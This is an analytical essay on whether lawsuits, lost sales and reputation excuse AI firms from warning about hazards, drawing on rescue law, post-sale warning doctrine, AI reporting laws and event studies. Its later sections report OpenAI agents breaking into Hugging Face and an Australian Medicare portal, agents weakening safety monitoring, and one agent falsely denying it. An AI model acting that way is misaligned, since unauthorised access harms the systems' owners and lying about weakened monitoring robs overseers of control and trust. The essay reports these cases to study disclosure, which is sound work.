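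The risk of lawsuits and penalties may be a weak excuse for silence. The firm can often leave out the customer's name and anything else the hospitals don't need. It might also have a legal defence. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, an influential summary of American law, courts are likely to excuse some disclosures of trade secrets that bear on public health or safety.

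The firm may be right to break a customer's confidence and still owe the customer compensation. The Supreme Court of Minnesota reached a similar result in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), where a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm and the ship damaged the dock. The court thought the crew had acted prudently but made the ship's owner pay $500 for the damage. Having to pay compensation excuses silence only if the amount is more than the firm should have to bear, and $30 million is less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue.

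### Suits without merit

Groundless lawsuits are the best excuse of the three. The people who bring them have no right to the firm's money, and most of the cost is a loss to society, since lawyers and engineers spend months on work that benefits nobody. The same groundless claim costs an innocent firm much less in Germany, where the loser normally pays both sides' lawyers, than in the United States, where each side normally pays its own.

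The $120 million should therefore count in full, but at only 0.3 per cent of the firm's revenue, it is too small to excuse silence. A small security company with revenue of $30 million and a legal defence that would cost $20 million would have a better case. It might reasonably refuse to publish a warning about somebody else's model, but it would still have to consider telling a government agency privately.

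Managers have to decide whether to warn before any court has ruled, and they will tend to think the claims against them are groundless. If the hypothetical firm's managers treated the whole $500 million as groundless claims, they would count more than three times as much toward its excuse as they should, because the firm already owes $350 million of that and only the remaining $150 million counts.

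### What rescue laws let people refuse

Some legislatures have had to define in law when the burden of helping excuses a person from doing so. Most of the English-speaking world has no general legal duty to rescue a stranger, but Vermont, Germany and France punish people who fail to help.

| | Vermont | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the duty arises | Someone is exposed to grave physical harm | An accident, common danger or emergency | Someone is in danger |
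| What excuses a person | Danger or peril to the helper, or interference with important duties to others | Anything that makes it unreasonable to expect help, particularly substantial danger to the helper or breach of other important duties | Risk to the helper or to third parties |
| Maximum penalty | $100 fine | One year in prison or a fine | Five years in prison and a €75,000 fine |

The Vermont wording comes from *Emergency medical care* (1968) on Vermont Statutes Online. The German wording comes from the translation of section 323c of the criminal code published by juris, and the French wording comes from a government answer in the Assemblée nationale that quotes article 223-6 of the penal code.

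The Vermont, German and French laws don't mention money. Vermont's "danger or peril" most naturally means physical danger, since the duty concerns physical harm. The German test is wide enough to include financial loss, but a court would have to weigh that loss against what the victim stood to lose. The government's answer cites a 2013 ruling that the French law requires people both to help in person and to call for help where necessary, though the text might seem to let them choose. Someone who could also close the dangerous connection might therefore have to do more than raise the alarm.

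Legislators wrote these laws with accidents in mind, and it is doubtful that they cover a flaw in an AI model. Service-Public.fr's *What is non-assistance to anyone in danger?* (2023) explains that the French offence requires a grave and imminent danger, which would probably exclude a flaw that nobody had yet exploited. German law could reach further, because a "common danger" exists when serious harm to an indefinite number of people is likely. But German criminal law punishes individuals, not companies, so the managers would be at risk. Courts do enforce the duty against ordinary people. Maastricht University's *German Amtsgericht on the duty to rescue* describes a local court that fined bystanders €2,400 to €3,600.

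### When the rescuer fears prosecution

German courts have considered cases in which a person could save others but might go to prison as a result. The leading example is a decision by the Federal Court of Justice, BGH (1993). Two men entered a house where 18 people lived. Somebody pushed a pram against the wooden staircase, poured heating oil over it and set it alight. Residents found the fire and put it out. The trial court could not establish which of the men had started it, or whether they had acted together, and acquitted both of attempted arson.

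The BGH sent the case back. Both men had been there when the fire began, and both had a duty to put it out, alert the residents or call for help, no matter who had lit it. The court held that the risk of being prosecuted does not in principle release anyone from this duty.

Heinrich's handout for law students, *Unterlassene Hilfeleistung; Behinderung von hilfeleistenden Personen, § 323c StGB* (2025), reports the prevailing view that people who caused an accident must always help if the prosecution they fear concerns that accident. If they fear prosecution for something else, courts weigh the seriousness of that offence against the seriousness of the danger, and the right not to incriminate oneself has much more weight than in the first case. Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH (1976), also accepted that a person's interest in their own defence can sometimes make it unreasonable to expect help,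 but held that fear of prosecution does not always do so.

People get less protection when they fear prosecution for causing the danger itself. Otherwise, the law would excuse an arsonist from waking the residents but require a passer-by to do so. The BGH has also held that someone who wrongfully created a danger has a special personal duty to avert it, in addition to everyone's duty under section 323c.

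An executive who skipped the safety test and feared prosecution for it would therefore get little help from German law. Suppose instead that a warning would lead investigators to search the firm's files and discover that the executive had evaded tax. A court would have to weigh the executive's interest in avoiding prosecution against the lives of fifty patients, and the executive's interest seems very unlikely to prevail.

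These cases concern criminal prosecution, while the hypothetical firm mostly fears having to pay damages. If the risk of prison doesn't excuse silence, the risk of paying damages hardly could. Companies also have a weaker claim than people to avoid incriminating themselves. Since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the US Supreme Court has denied them the constitutional privilege that protects individuals. The firm can also warn hospitals without confessing, by telling them which connection to close but not who skipped the test.

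### The manufacturer's duty to warn after a sale

American law usually treats failing to help as less serious than doing harm, but a company that sold a dangerous product has done more than fail to help. In *The Case for a Duty to Rescue*, Weinrib (1980) discusses an old English case, *Newton v. Ellis*, in which a man dug a hole in a road and left it unlit, and a carriage ran into it at night. The man argued that he had only failed to put up a light. The court refused to separate this failure from the digging, since his argument would have put him in the same position as everyone else who had not lit the hole. Weinrib's test, much like Barry's, is whether the risk would have existed without the defendant. By that test, the invented firm's silence is closer to leaving the hole unlit than to ignoring a drowning child.

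In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), the Supreme Court of Michigan held that the company had a duty to warn once it knew that the brakes on some new Buicks could fail. General Motors had told dealers to repair any affected car that came in, but it did not warn the owners. A mechanic was badly hurt when a colleague forgot that a customer's brakes were not working and drove the car into him.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, stated a general rule in section 10 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). A seller must give a warning after the sale if a reasonable person in its position would do so, which requires four things:

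- The seller knows, or ought to know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
- A warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of providing a warning.

The last condition concerns cost, so it matters what "burden" includes. In *Patton v. Hutchinson Wil-Rich* (1993), the Supreme Court of Kansas listed factors for deciding whether a warning is reasonable, including the economic burden of identifying and contacting the product's current users. This burden can be heavy for a company whose old farm machines have passed through several owners.

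Neither the Kansas list nor section 10 includes lost sales or the risk of being sued. A court could still read "burden" widely enough to include lost sales, but it would have to explain why a seller may keep money it earns because buyers don't know about a danger. Counting the risk of being sued would be strange, since a seller who breaches the duty to warn is liable for the harm that follows.

Under this test, the hypothetical firm could hardly argue that warning its customers is too burdensome, because it has an account for every hospital that uses its model and an email costs almost nothing. It is harder to say whether the firm must warn hospitals that have never bought the model, because courts developed the duty to warn mainly for users.

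The firm has a better defence in arguing that its software may not be a "product". Van der Merwe and his co-authors report that most courts to consider the question have not treated software as a product unless it was part of a physical one, although some states may decide otherwise for AI. Section 10 also binds only where courts adopt it. But ordinary negligence law would still require the firm to take reasonable care.

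The firm could not defend itself just by showing that its rivals keep quiet too. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. The court found the owner at fault even though most tugboats lacked one, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost without it.

### What AI laws require firms to report

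Three recent laws require frontier AI firms to tell governments about serious incidents.

| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | What a firm may keep from the public | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Trade secrets and details that would endanger security | In force since January 2026 |
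| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Much the same | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; as little as two days under the accompanying code of practice | Trade secrets and other confidential information that regulators receive | Duty in force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

California lets developers remove sensitive details from the safety documents they publish, but they can't use this exception to avoid reporting an incident. They must also describe what they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The state exempts incident reports from its public records law, so a firm that fears giving evidence to rivals or plaintiffs has less reason to withhold a warning from the government than from the public.

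All three laws cover harm that has happened better than hazards a firm has just discovered. In Europe a "serious incident" includes a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so an attack that shut down a hospital might well qualify, but a flaw that nobody had used would not. California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, along with some thefts of models and losses of control. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so it may exclude attacks that outsiders direct.

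Firms do have some duties before anyone is hurt. SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the European code of practice must give regulators a report on each model's systemic risks and update it when those risks change materially. But these reports go to governments, so a firm could comply with all three laws without warning the hospitals or anyone else in danger.

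Silence can also bring penalties. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which the invented firm earns in about 13 minutes. The European Union can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or $1.2 billion. At the maximum European fine, a 42 per cent chance of being caught would make the expected fine larger than the whole $0.5 billion in legal costs. Where the law requires a report, a lawyer's advice to say nothing is not even a good legal excuse.

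### Whether to protect firms that disclose

If legal risk discourages warnings, governments could reduce the risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and related fields. Participants asked what would protect a developer that disclosed a danger before anyone could prevent it. They suggested safe harbours, rules that shield people who meet certain conditions from legal consequences. Without them, according to the report, companies and others may have strong reasons to suppress information.

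This is informed opinion, not a measurement of how often firms have stayed silent for fear of lawsuits. To reduce the danger of disclosure, workshop participants also favoured sharing general findings widely but giving details only to trusted technical bodies. They wanted an independent organisation to receive reports, and cited the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and others report safety problems in confidence. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

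The main objection to safe harbours is that the fear of paying damages also makes companies careful. Suppose a safety test costs $20 million and reduces the chance of a $500 million accident from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. The test prevents expected harm of

(0.10 − 0.02) × $500 million = $40 million.

If a test costs $20 million and prevents $40 million of expected harm, a firm that must pay for accidents will run it. But if a safe harbour cancels the firm's liability whenever it promptly discloses a flaw, the firm can skip the test, wait for trouble and then disclose. The firm saves $20 million, and others bear an extra $40 million of expected harm.

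A narrower shield avoids this. It could protect the firm from claims that arise only because it gave the warning, such as the customer's $30 million claim for breach of confidence, and cover its legal costs when it defeats a groundless suit. The hospitals could still sue over the skipped test. American courts already apply a similar rule. When someone takes a safety measure after an injury, the plaintiff generally can't use the measure to prove negligence, but can still sue and prove negligence in other ways.

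A law that protects rescuers from liability can protect the wrong conduct. Vermont's statute excuses unpaid helpers from paying damages unless they are grossly negligent. In *Hardingham v. United Counselling Service*, a man who had drunk windscreen-wiper fluid went blind. He sued people who had helped him for not telling medical staff what he had drunk. The trial court held that the statute protected them, even though they had left out the fact the doctors most needed. A safe harbour for AI firms should therefore depend on what a warning contains, so that a vague notice about "unusual activity" would not get the same protection as clear instructions.

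Capping liability for everyone would be a cruder solution. Kierans and colleagues describe the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident to the maximum insurance available to it. They suggest certification on this model to encourage AI companies to adopt rigorous safety practices. But a simple cap would protect a silent firm as much as an honest one. It also wouldn't reduce the harm, so victims would bear any losses above the cap.

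Van der Merwe and his co-authors also argue that lawsuits probably deter AI firms too little already, because victims find it hard to prove that a particular model caused their injury and no company can pay more than it has. This is a reason not to shield careless development, but a much weaker reason not to protect disclosure, which would help victims prove their claims.

Some legal protections avoid this trade-off because they cover people other than the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, recommends protection for whistleblowers and safe harbours for outside researchers who test models. An outside researcher who finds a flaw has no skipped test to hide, so protecting that researcher does not make the developer less careful.

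Openness may sometimes reduce a firm's legal costs even when no law shields it from liability. Kierans and colleagues cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, which found that thorough records of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its liability. But it is much easier for a firm to produce records of good practice than to admit that it skipped a test, so the finding is only modest evidence that a warning would save a firm as much money as it costs.

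### Lawsuits over cooperation

Antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that restrict competition, creates a different kind of legal risk. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), the subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made such an agreement, and cite the leaders' public support for slowing AI development.

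Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses. If ten million subscribers had each lost $20, the companies would owe $600 million. The companies also could not count on safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence.

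This risk gives a firm some reason to hesitate before joining an agreed slowdown, but almost no reason to withhold a warning. A company that tells hospitals about a flaw on its own initiative has not made an agreement with anyone. Exchanging technical details of a shared flaw falls between the two, because competitors have to talk to each other but can fix the flaw together and still compete over everything else.

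Industry leaders disagree about how much antitrust law hinders cooperation on safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for one. If Altman is right, antitrust law doesn't excuse companies for failing to cooperate on most safety problems. If Amodei is right, a firm that blames the law should, by Goodin's reasoning, be able to show that it asked for a waiver.

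In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most antitrust experts who answered a question on the subject opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a joint plan. But its answer does not prevent private lawsuits, so it would not have protected the four companies from their subscribers.

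The experts' caution is reasonable, because competitors who are allowed to discuss safety freely could also agree to hide their hazards. If ten firms have the same flaw, each might save money if they all say nothing. A waiver that covered agreements to warn customers, but not agreements to hide hazards from them, would remove the obstacle without creating a new reason for silence.

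## What warnings have cost the firms that gave them

The 2 per cent fall in the invented firm's share price is an assumption. Economists have estimated how far share prices fell after carmakers recalled cars and software companies admitted flaws, and their estimates range from nothing to a few per cent. There is much less evidence about AI companies, and most of it comes from a handful of cases in 2026.

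### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's value. The fall in the share price is a poor guide by itself, because shares also rise and fall with the rest of the market. Researchers therefore look first at an ordinary period before the news, to see how the share usually moves when the market moves. Stephan (2018), in *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, an undergraduate thesis, uses 120 trading days ending shortly before the announcement. The abnormal return on the day of the news is then

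*AR* = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *R*ₘ).

*R* is the share's actual return that day and *R*ₘ is the market's. The part in brackets is the return one would normally expect, where *α* is the share's return on a day when the market doesn't move and *β* measures how strongly the share follows the market.

Suppose the invented firm's *α* is zero and its *β* is 1.5. On the day it warns the hospitals, the market falls 0.4 per cent and the firm's shares fall 2.6 per cent. The shares would normally have fallen 0.6 per cent, so the abnormal return is −2 per cent, or −$16 billion. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns for several days around the news, average the totals over many companies, and test whether the average could easily have arisen by chance.

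This method cannot easily separate the cost of a hazard from the cost of announcing it. When a carmaker announces that its brakes are faulty, investors learn about the brakes and the announcement at the same moment, but the brakes would have cost the company money even if a journalist had found the fault first. To know what the warning cost, we would have to know what silence would have cost. Let *F* be the fall in the firm's value if it gives the warning, *p* the chance that the hazard would come out anyway, and *G* the fall in that case. The cost of warning is

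*F* − *p* × *G*.

Suppose a firm would lose $16 billion by warning of a hazard, and $20 billion if it stayed silent and the hazard came to light, because customers would also resent the concealment. If the chance of exposure is three in ten, the expected loss from silence is $6 billion, so the net cost of warning is $10 billion. If the chance is eight in ten, the net cost is zero. An event study of warnings estimates only the loss from warning, so it tends to make warnings look more expensive than they are.

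Investors' expectations can make a study understate how much a warning lowered a firm's share price. If investors already thought there was an even chance of a warning, the share price will have fallen by about half of the full amount before the warning, and the study will detect only the other half.

The method also requires a share price. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that both companies were still preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, so nobody could have used the method on their warnings up to then.

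### Product recalls

The best-known event study of recalls is Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*. It found that carmakers lost more in value than the recalls directly cost them, and that competitors lost value too. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, re-examined the same data but kept only recalls that did not overlap with others. They thought that if a company recalled one model in March and another in April, it was hard to tell which recall moved the share price. Stephan later looked at recalls of more than 250,000 cars. The figures for the first two studies are as Stephan reports them, and all three studies cover the eleven trading days around the announcement.

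| Study | Car recalls | Average abnormal return | Same percentage of the invented firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrell and Peltzman | 63, from 1975 to 1981 | −2.48% | −$19.8 billion |
| Hoffer and colleagues | 29, from the same years | −0.31%, not statistically significant | −$2.5 billion |
| Stephan | 201, from 1980 to 2016 | +0.30%, not statistically significant | +$2.4 billion |

The re-examination weakens the original finding but doesn't show that recalls cost firms nothing. It uses only 29 recalls, and if share prices varied as much around them as around Stephan's, the true average change could plausibly lie anywhere from a loss of 2 per cent to a gain of 1.5 per cent. Stephan's larger sample gives a narrower range, from a loss of about 0.4 per cent to a gain of about 1 per cent, which would exclude a typical fall of 2 per cent. But Stephan doesn't mention removing overlapping recalls,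 and admits that recalling 250,000 cars is a much bigger event for Kia than for Ford.

Stephan suggests that investors now expect recalls and that share prices already reflect them. If so, recalls still cost carmakers money, but investors learn little from any one announcement. A frontier AI firm's first serious warning would surprise investors much more than a carmaker's hundredth recall, so it might cause a larger fall in the share price.

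A recall also involves more than a warning. The carmaker usually repairs the cars for free. It also exposes itself to product liability law and has to deal with regulators, according to Astvansh, Antia and Tellis's (2024) review of four decades of research on recalls. The invented firm only has to tell the hospitals what it has found, though it may later have to pay for repairs as well.

Some of the loss may be temporary. Jovanovic, in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, models a recall as a sign that the company took too little care. The company's price and value drop, then recover steadily until the next defect. He estimates that reputation makes up 8.3 per cent of a company's value, which for the invented firm would be about $66 billion. But in the model investors punish the firm for carelessness, not for honesty, so staying silent would avoid that loss only until someone else found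 the flaw.

The evidence is mixed on whether competitors gain. Hoffer and colleagues found no significant effect on them. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) found that a wave of toy recalls in 2007 had sizeable effects on manufacturers that had recalled nothing, but that companies that recalled one type of toy did not lose disproportionately on their other types. The invented firm expects three quarters of its lost sales to go to rivals. If customers instead became wary of every company's models, its sales might fall just as much, but it would lose less ground to its competitors.

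### Software flaws and data breaches

Software flaws are a closer comparison. Telang and Wattal (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, collected reports of flaws from newspapers and security organisations such as CERT. Software makers lost on average about 0.6 per cent of their market value when a flaw became public, which would be $4.8 billion for the invented firm. The loss was larger for severe flaws, for small companies, for companies in competitive markets, and when the company had no patch ready.

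That last result gives a firm a financial reason to finish the repair before announcing the flaw. The delay may also suit potential victims, as long as attackers haven't found the flaw, but hospitals that could protect themselves by closing one connection gain nothing by waiting for a perfect repair.

Companies seem to lose more when an attack has already succeeded. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004), in *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value*, found that breached companies lost an average of 2.1 per cent of their market value within two days, while companies that sell security products gained 1.4 per cent. Much of the 2.1 per cent must reflect the breach itself, and a warning that prevented a breach would save the company part of this loss.

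The most useful comparison is by Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*. They separated attacks that companies had disclosed themselves from attacks that companies had kept quiet about and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7 per cent after the first kind and by about 3.6 per cent, in the month of discovery, after the second. If both figures applied to the same flaw, silence would cost more on average whenever the chance of discovery was above

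0.7 ÷ 3.6 = 19 per cent.

They probably don't apply to the same flaw. The authors think managers tend to hide the worst attacks, so the larger fall may be due to the severity of the attacks rather than anger at the concealment. The true threshold is therefore probably higher than 19 per cent, but nobody knows by how much.

### What companies tell investors about AI

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) compares 9,001 incidents since 2016 in which AI systems caused harm with what 328 companies told investors in 18,229 filings to the American securities regulator, the SEC. Language models sorted the incidents and the passages about risk into 24 types of harm, and people checked samples of the results. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could then check whether the company's filings had named that type of harm before the incident, and whether its next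 filing named it.

| | Named before the incident | Not named before |
|---|---|---|
| Named in the next filing | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Not named in the next filing | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already named that type of harm in its filings. Around the same time, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent. Alphabet did not name that type of harm in its filings before or afterwards.

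Filings covered 67 per cent of incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but only 2 per cent of those that damaged public information, democracy or the distribution of power. They missed 41 per cent of the incidents that harmed individuals or organisations and 78 per cent of those that harmed society. The researchers conclude that companies report risks to themselves rather than the harm they do to others. Fraud fits this pattern. Scammers who use a company's AI hurt their victims much more than they hurt the company, and filings missed 42 per cent of these cases.

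The differences are too large to be due to chance. When the researchers shuffled the types of harm among each company's incidents, the expected share of social harms that filings had named in advance was 29 per cent. The actual share was 1 per cent. Disclosure has improved, as filings missed 68 per cent of incidents in 2022 but 26 per cent in the first half of 2026.

Even the better figures overstate how much warning anyone received. The study counted a general sentence about the risks of AI as disclosure of the relevant type of harm, though no hospital could use such a sentence to protect itself. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents. The study also leaves out companies that don't file with the SEC, such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

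The researchers observed what companies disclosed but not what disclosure cost them, so they could not tell whether an omitted harm cost the company nothing or the company had hidden the cost. But companies do disclose the risks that threaten them most, which one might not expect if fear of losing money were the main reason for silence. Securities law explains much of this, since it requires companies to report what matters to investors. For harm to outsiders, the bigger problem may be that companies lose too little money by staying silent, rather than that warnings are too expensive. Even hiding a problem from investors can cost a company little. Altaba, formerly Yahoo, agreed to pay the SEC $35 million, which the invented firm earns in less than eight hours, after failing to disclose a massive data breach.

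### What may deter AI developers

Some hazards arise before a company releases anything, because developers use their most capable models to write code, train other models and do research. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, discuss why a developer might not want to describe this work:

- Competitors could learn how it trains its models or what it plans to build next.
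- If it revealed that it was moving computing power to internal research, competitors might speed up their own.
- If it admitted that models worked with little human supervision, the public and regulators might object.
- Attackers, or a misaligned model, could use details of its safeguards to get round them.
- Testing internal models often enough to report on them takes time and computing power.

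Charnock and colleagues think developers can avoid most of these costs by publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or outside reviewers under confidentiality agreements. They concede that this can't fully protect a company's reputation, since a regulator may dislike what it reads. They add that a company benefits from discovering such problems before they cause accidents.

Their list is plausible, but it comes from reasoning about developers' interests. They did not ask companies why they had kept something quiet, or estimate the cost of any item. Embarrassment also differs as a cost from the loss of a trade secret, because a company that hides its lack of supervision to avoid criticism may well deserve that criticism.

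### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the researchers found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The firms told the American government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public.

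The public had already heard part of this before the companies made their statement. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency called for faster encryption upgrades and cited private disclosures from AI companies, while a separate government statement the same day denied that there was an "immediate and widespread threat". It also reports that cryptocurrencies plunged that week and the shares of cybersecurity companies soared. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that after the companies' statement, bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 and then lost the gain the same day.

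Several announcements came in the same week, so nobody could say how much each one moved prices. The losses fell on people who held cryptocurrencies, not on the two AI companies, so they were third-party costs. The vagueness of the warning may have added to these losses, because holders could not tell whether the weaknesses affected bitcoin. Naming the algorithm would have removed that doubt, but it would also have shown attackers where to look.

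Both companies now plan to move their own systems to newer encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. This will be expensive, but the warning did not cause the expense, since the companies would have had to protect themselves from the weaknesses anyway.

It is too early to know whether the announcement will cost either company customers, but there is little reason to expect it to. The weaknesses lie in mathematics that everyone uses, and neither company created them. A firm that finds a flaw in a rival's model usually loses little by warning of it, and these two companies were in much the same position. The case therefore shows that competitors can warn together and consult a government first, but it shows little about whether either company would give a warning that drove away its own customers.

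### OpenAI's misbehaving agents

OpenAI has also disclosed problems with its own models. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it published a report admitting that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that by 16 October the company had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence. Most of the cases were from May or June. Four days later OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents had falsely denied doing so.

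These disclosures were embarrassing, but it is hard to find evidence that they hurt OpenAI's business. Within a week of the Hugging Face report, the company announced that it would soon release Astra to the general public, with its most powerful cybersecurity abilities initially limited to trusted testers. It also continued to prepare for a share sale that Axios called potentially record-breaking. OpenAI did have to pay for the pause and the extra monitoring that followed the break-in, but it would have needed both to make its models safer even if it had told nobody.

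OpenAI's experience is weak evidence that disclosing hazards does little harm to a firm's business, because demand for AI was growing fast and the company might have grown faster without the bad publicity. Most of the published cases also came out months after the event. Other developers could learn from them, but it was too late for victims to prevent the harm.

### The Medicare breach

The victim in one of these cases was the Australian government. Most of the dates come from documents tabled in parliament in November 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates in Australian time.

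| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, whose task was to research medical spending, breaks into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of earlier runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public |
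| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| 19 September | By now the prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials know |

OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information. The company offered to brief the agency and supply evidence.

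OpenAI sent the email 83 days after the breach. It says it did not know what had happened for the first eight weeks. It then waited another 29 days. According to the company's account, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), it wanted to finish its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed report, but it accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. This reason has nothing to do with lost sales, competitors or lawsuits. Outsiders may suspect other motives, but there is no published evidence of any.

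Wanting to be accurate is a good reason for a short delay, but it doesn't justify four weeks of silence, because OpenAI could have sent a brief notice in August and the details later. That notice would have placed almost no burden on OpenAI and would have let the agency secure the portal while the investigation continued.

*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that officials were furious about the delay. OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company identified four agencies whose systems its models had reached and set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk. *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that its chief strategy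 officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October and that the company admitted botching its handling of the incident. The breach has also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

The known consequences are political, and no figure exists for any business OpenAI lost. Some of these consequences would have followed even a prompt warning, because the agent had broken into a government system. But the prime minister's complaint about the delay and the part of the apology that concerns OpenAI's response resulted from waiting. The late warning almost certainly hurt OpenAI more than an early one would have.

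Where the company sent its warning also mattered, because staff checked that inbox once a day. Nine days passed before the most senior officials knew. The agency was responsible for most of the delay, but a company that has broken into a government's computers can be expected to report it by phone.

### Warnings that bring in business

A warning can also benefit the firm that gives it. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers who disclose more can earn greater trust from governments and the public, partly because others can check a company's later claims against its earlier ones. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and others, who found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk.

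Some warnings also serve as advertisements. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described new attacks on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The post alerted cryptographers to the problems and showed what Anthropic's model could do. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, it warned people about the model and told potential customers how capable it was.

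General warnings do even less harm to the firms that give them. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in a joint letter that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They listed hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. A letter signed by so many competitors doesn't make any one company look dangerous, and several signatories sell tools for defence.

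On Collins's account, such gains reduce the net sacrifice, which for the invented firm was $0.3 billion when measured by lost profit. If it can also expect its honesty to attract customers who bring in $0.4 billion of profit, the sacrifice becomes

$0.3 billion − $0.4 billion = −$0.1 billion.

The firm would then come out ahead by warning, and it could not plead cost at all.

Companies probably can't count on a warning to raise their standing when the flaw is in their own product. The clearest examples of such gains come from warnings about other people's systems or dangers that the whole industry shares. A company that profits from warnings also has a reason to exaggerate them, and hospitals that receive too many will start to ignore them. Companies reported fewer than 2 per cent of the 1,901 incidents themselves, which suggests that few expect any reward for speaking first about their own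 systems.
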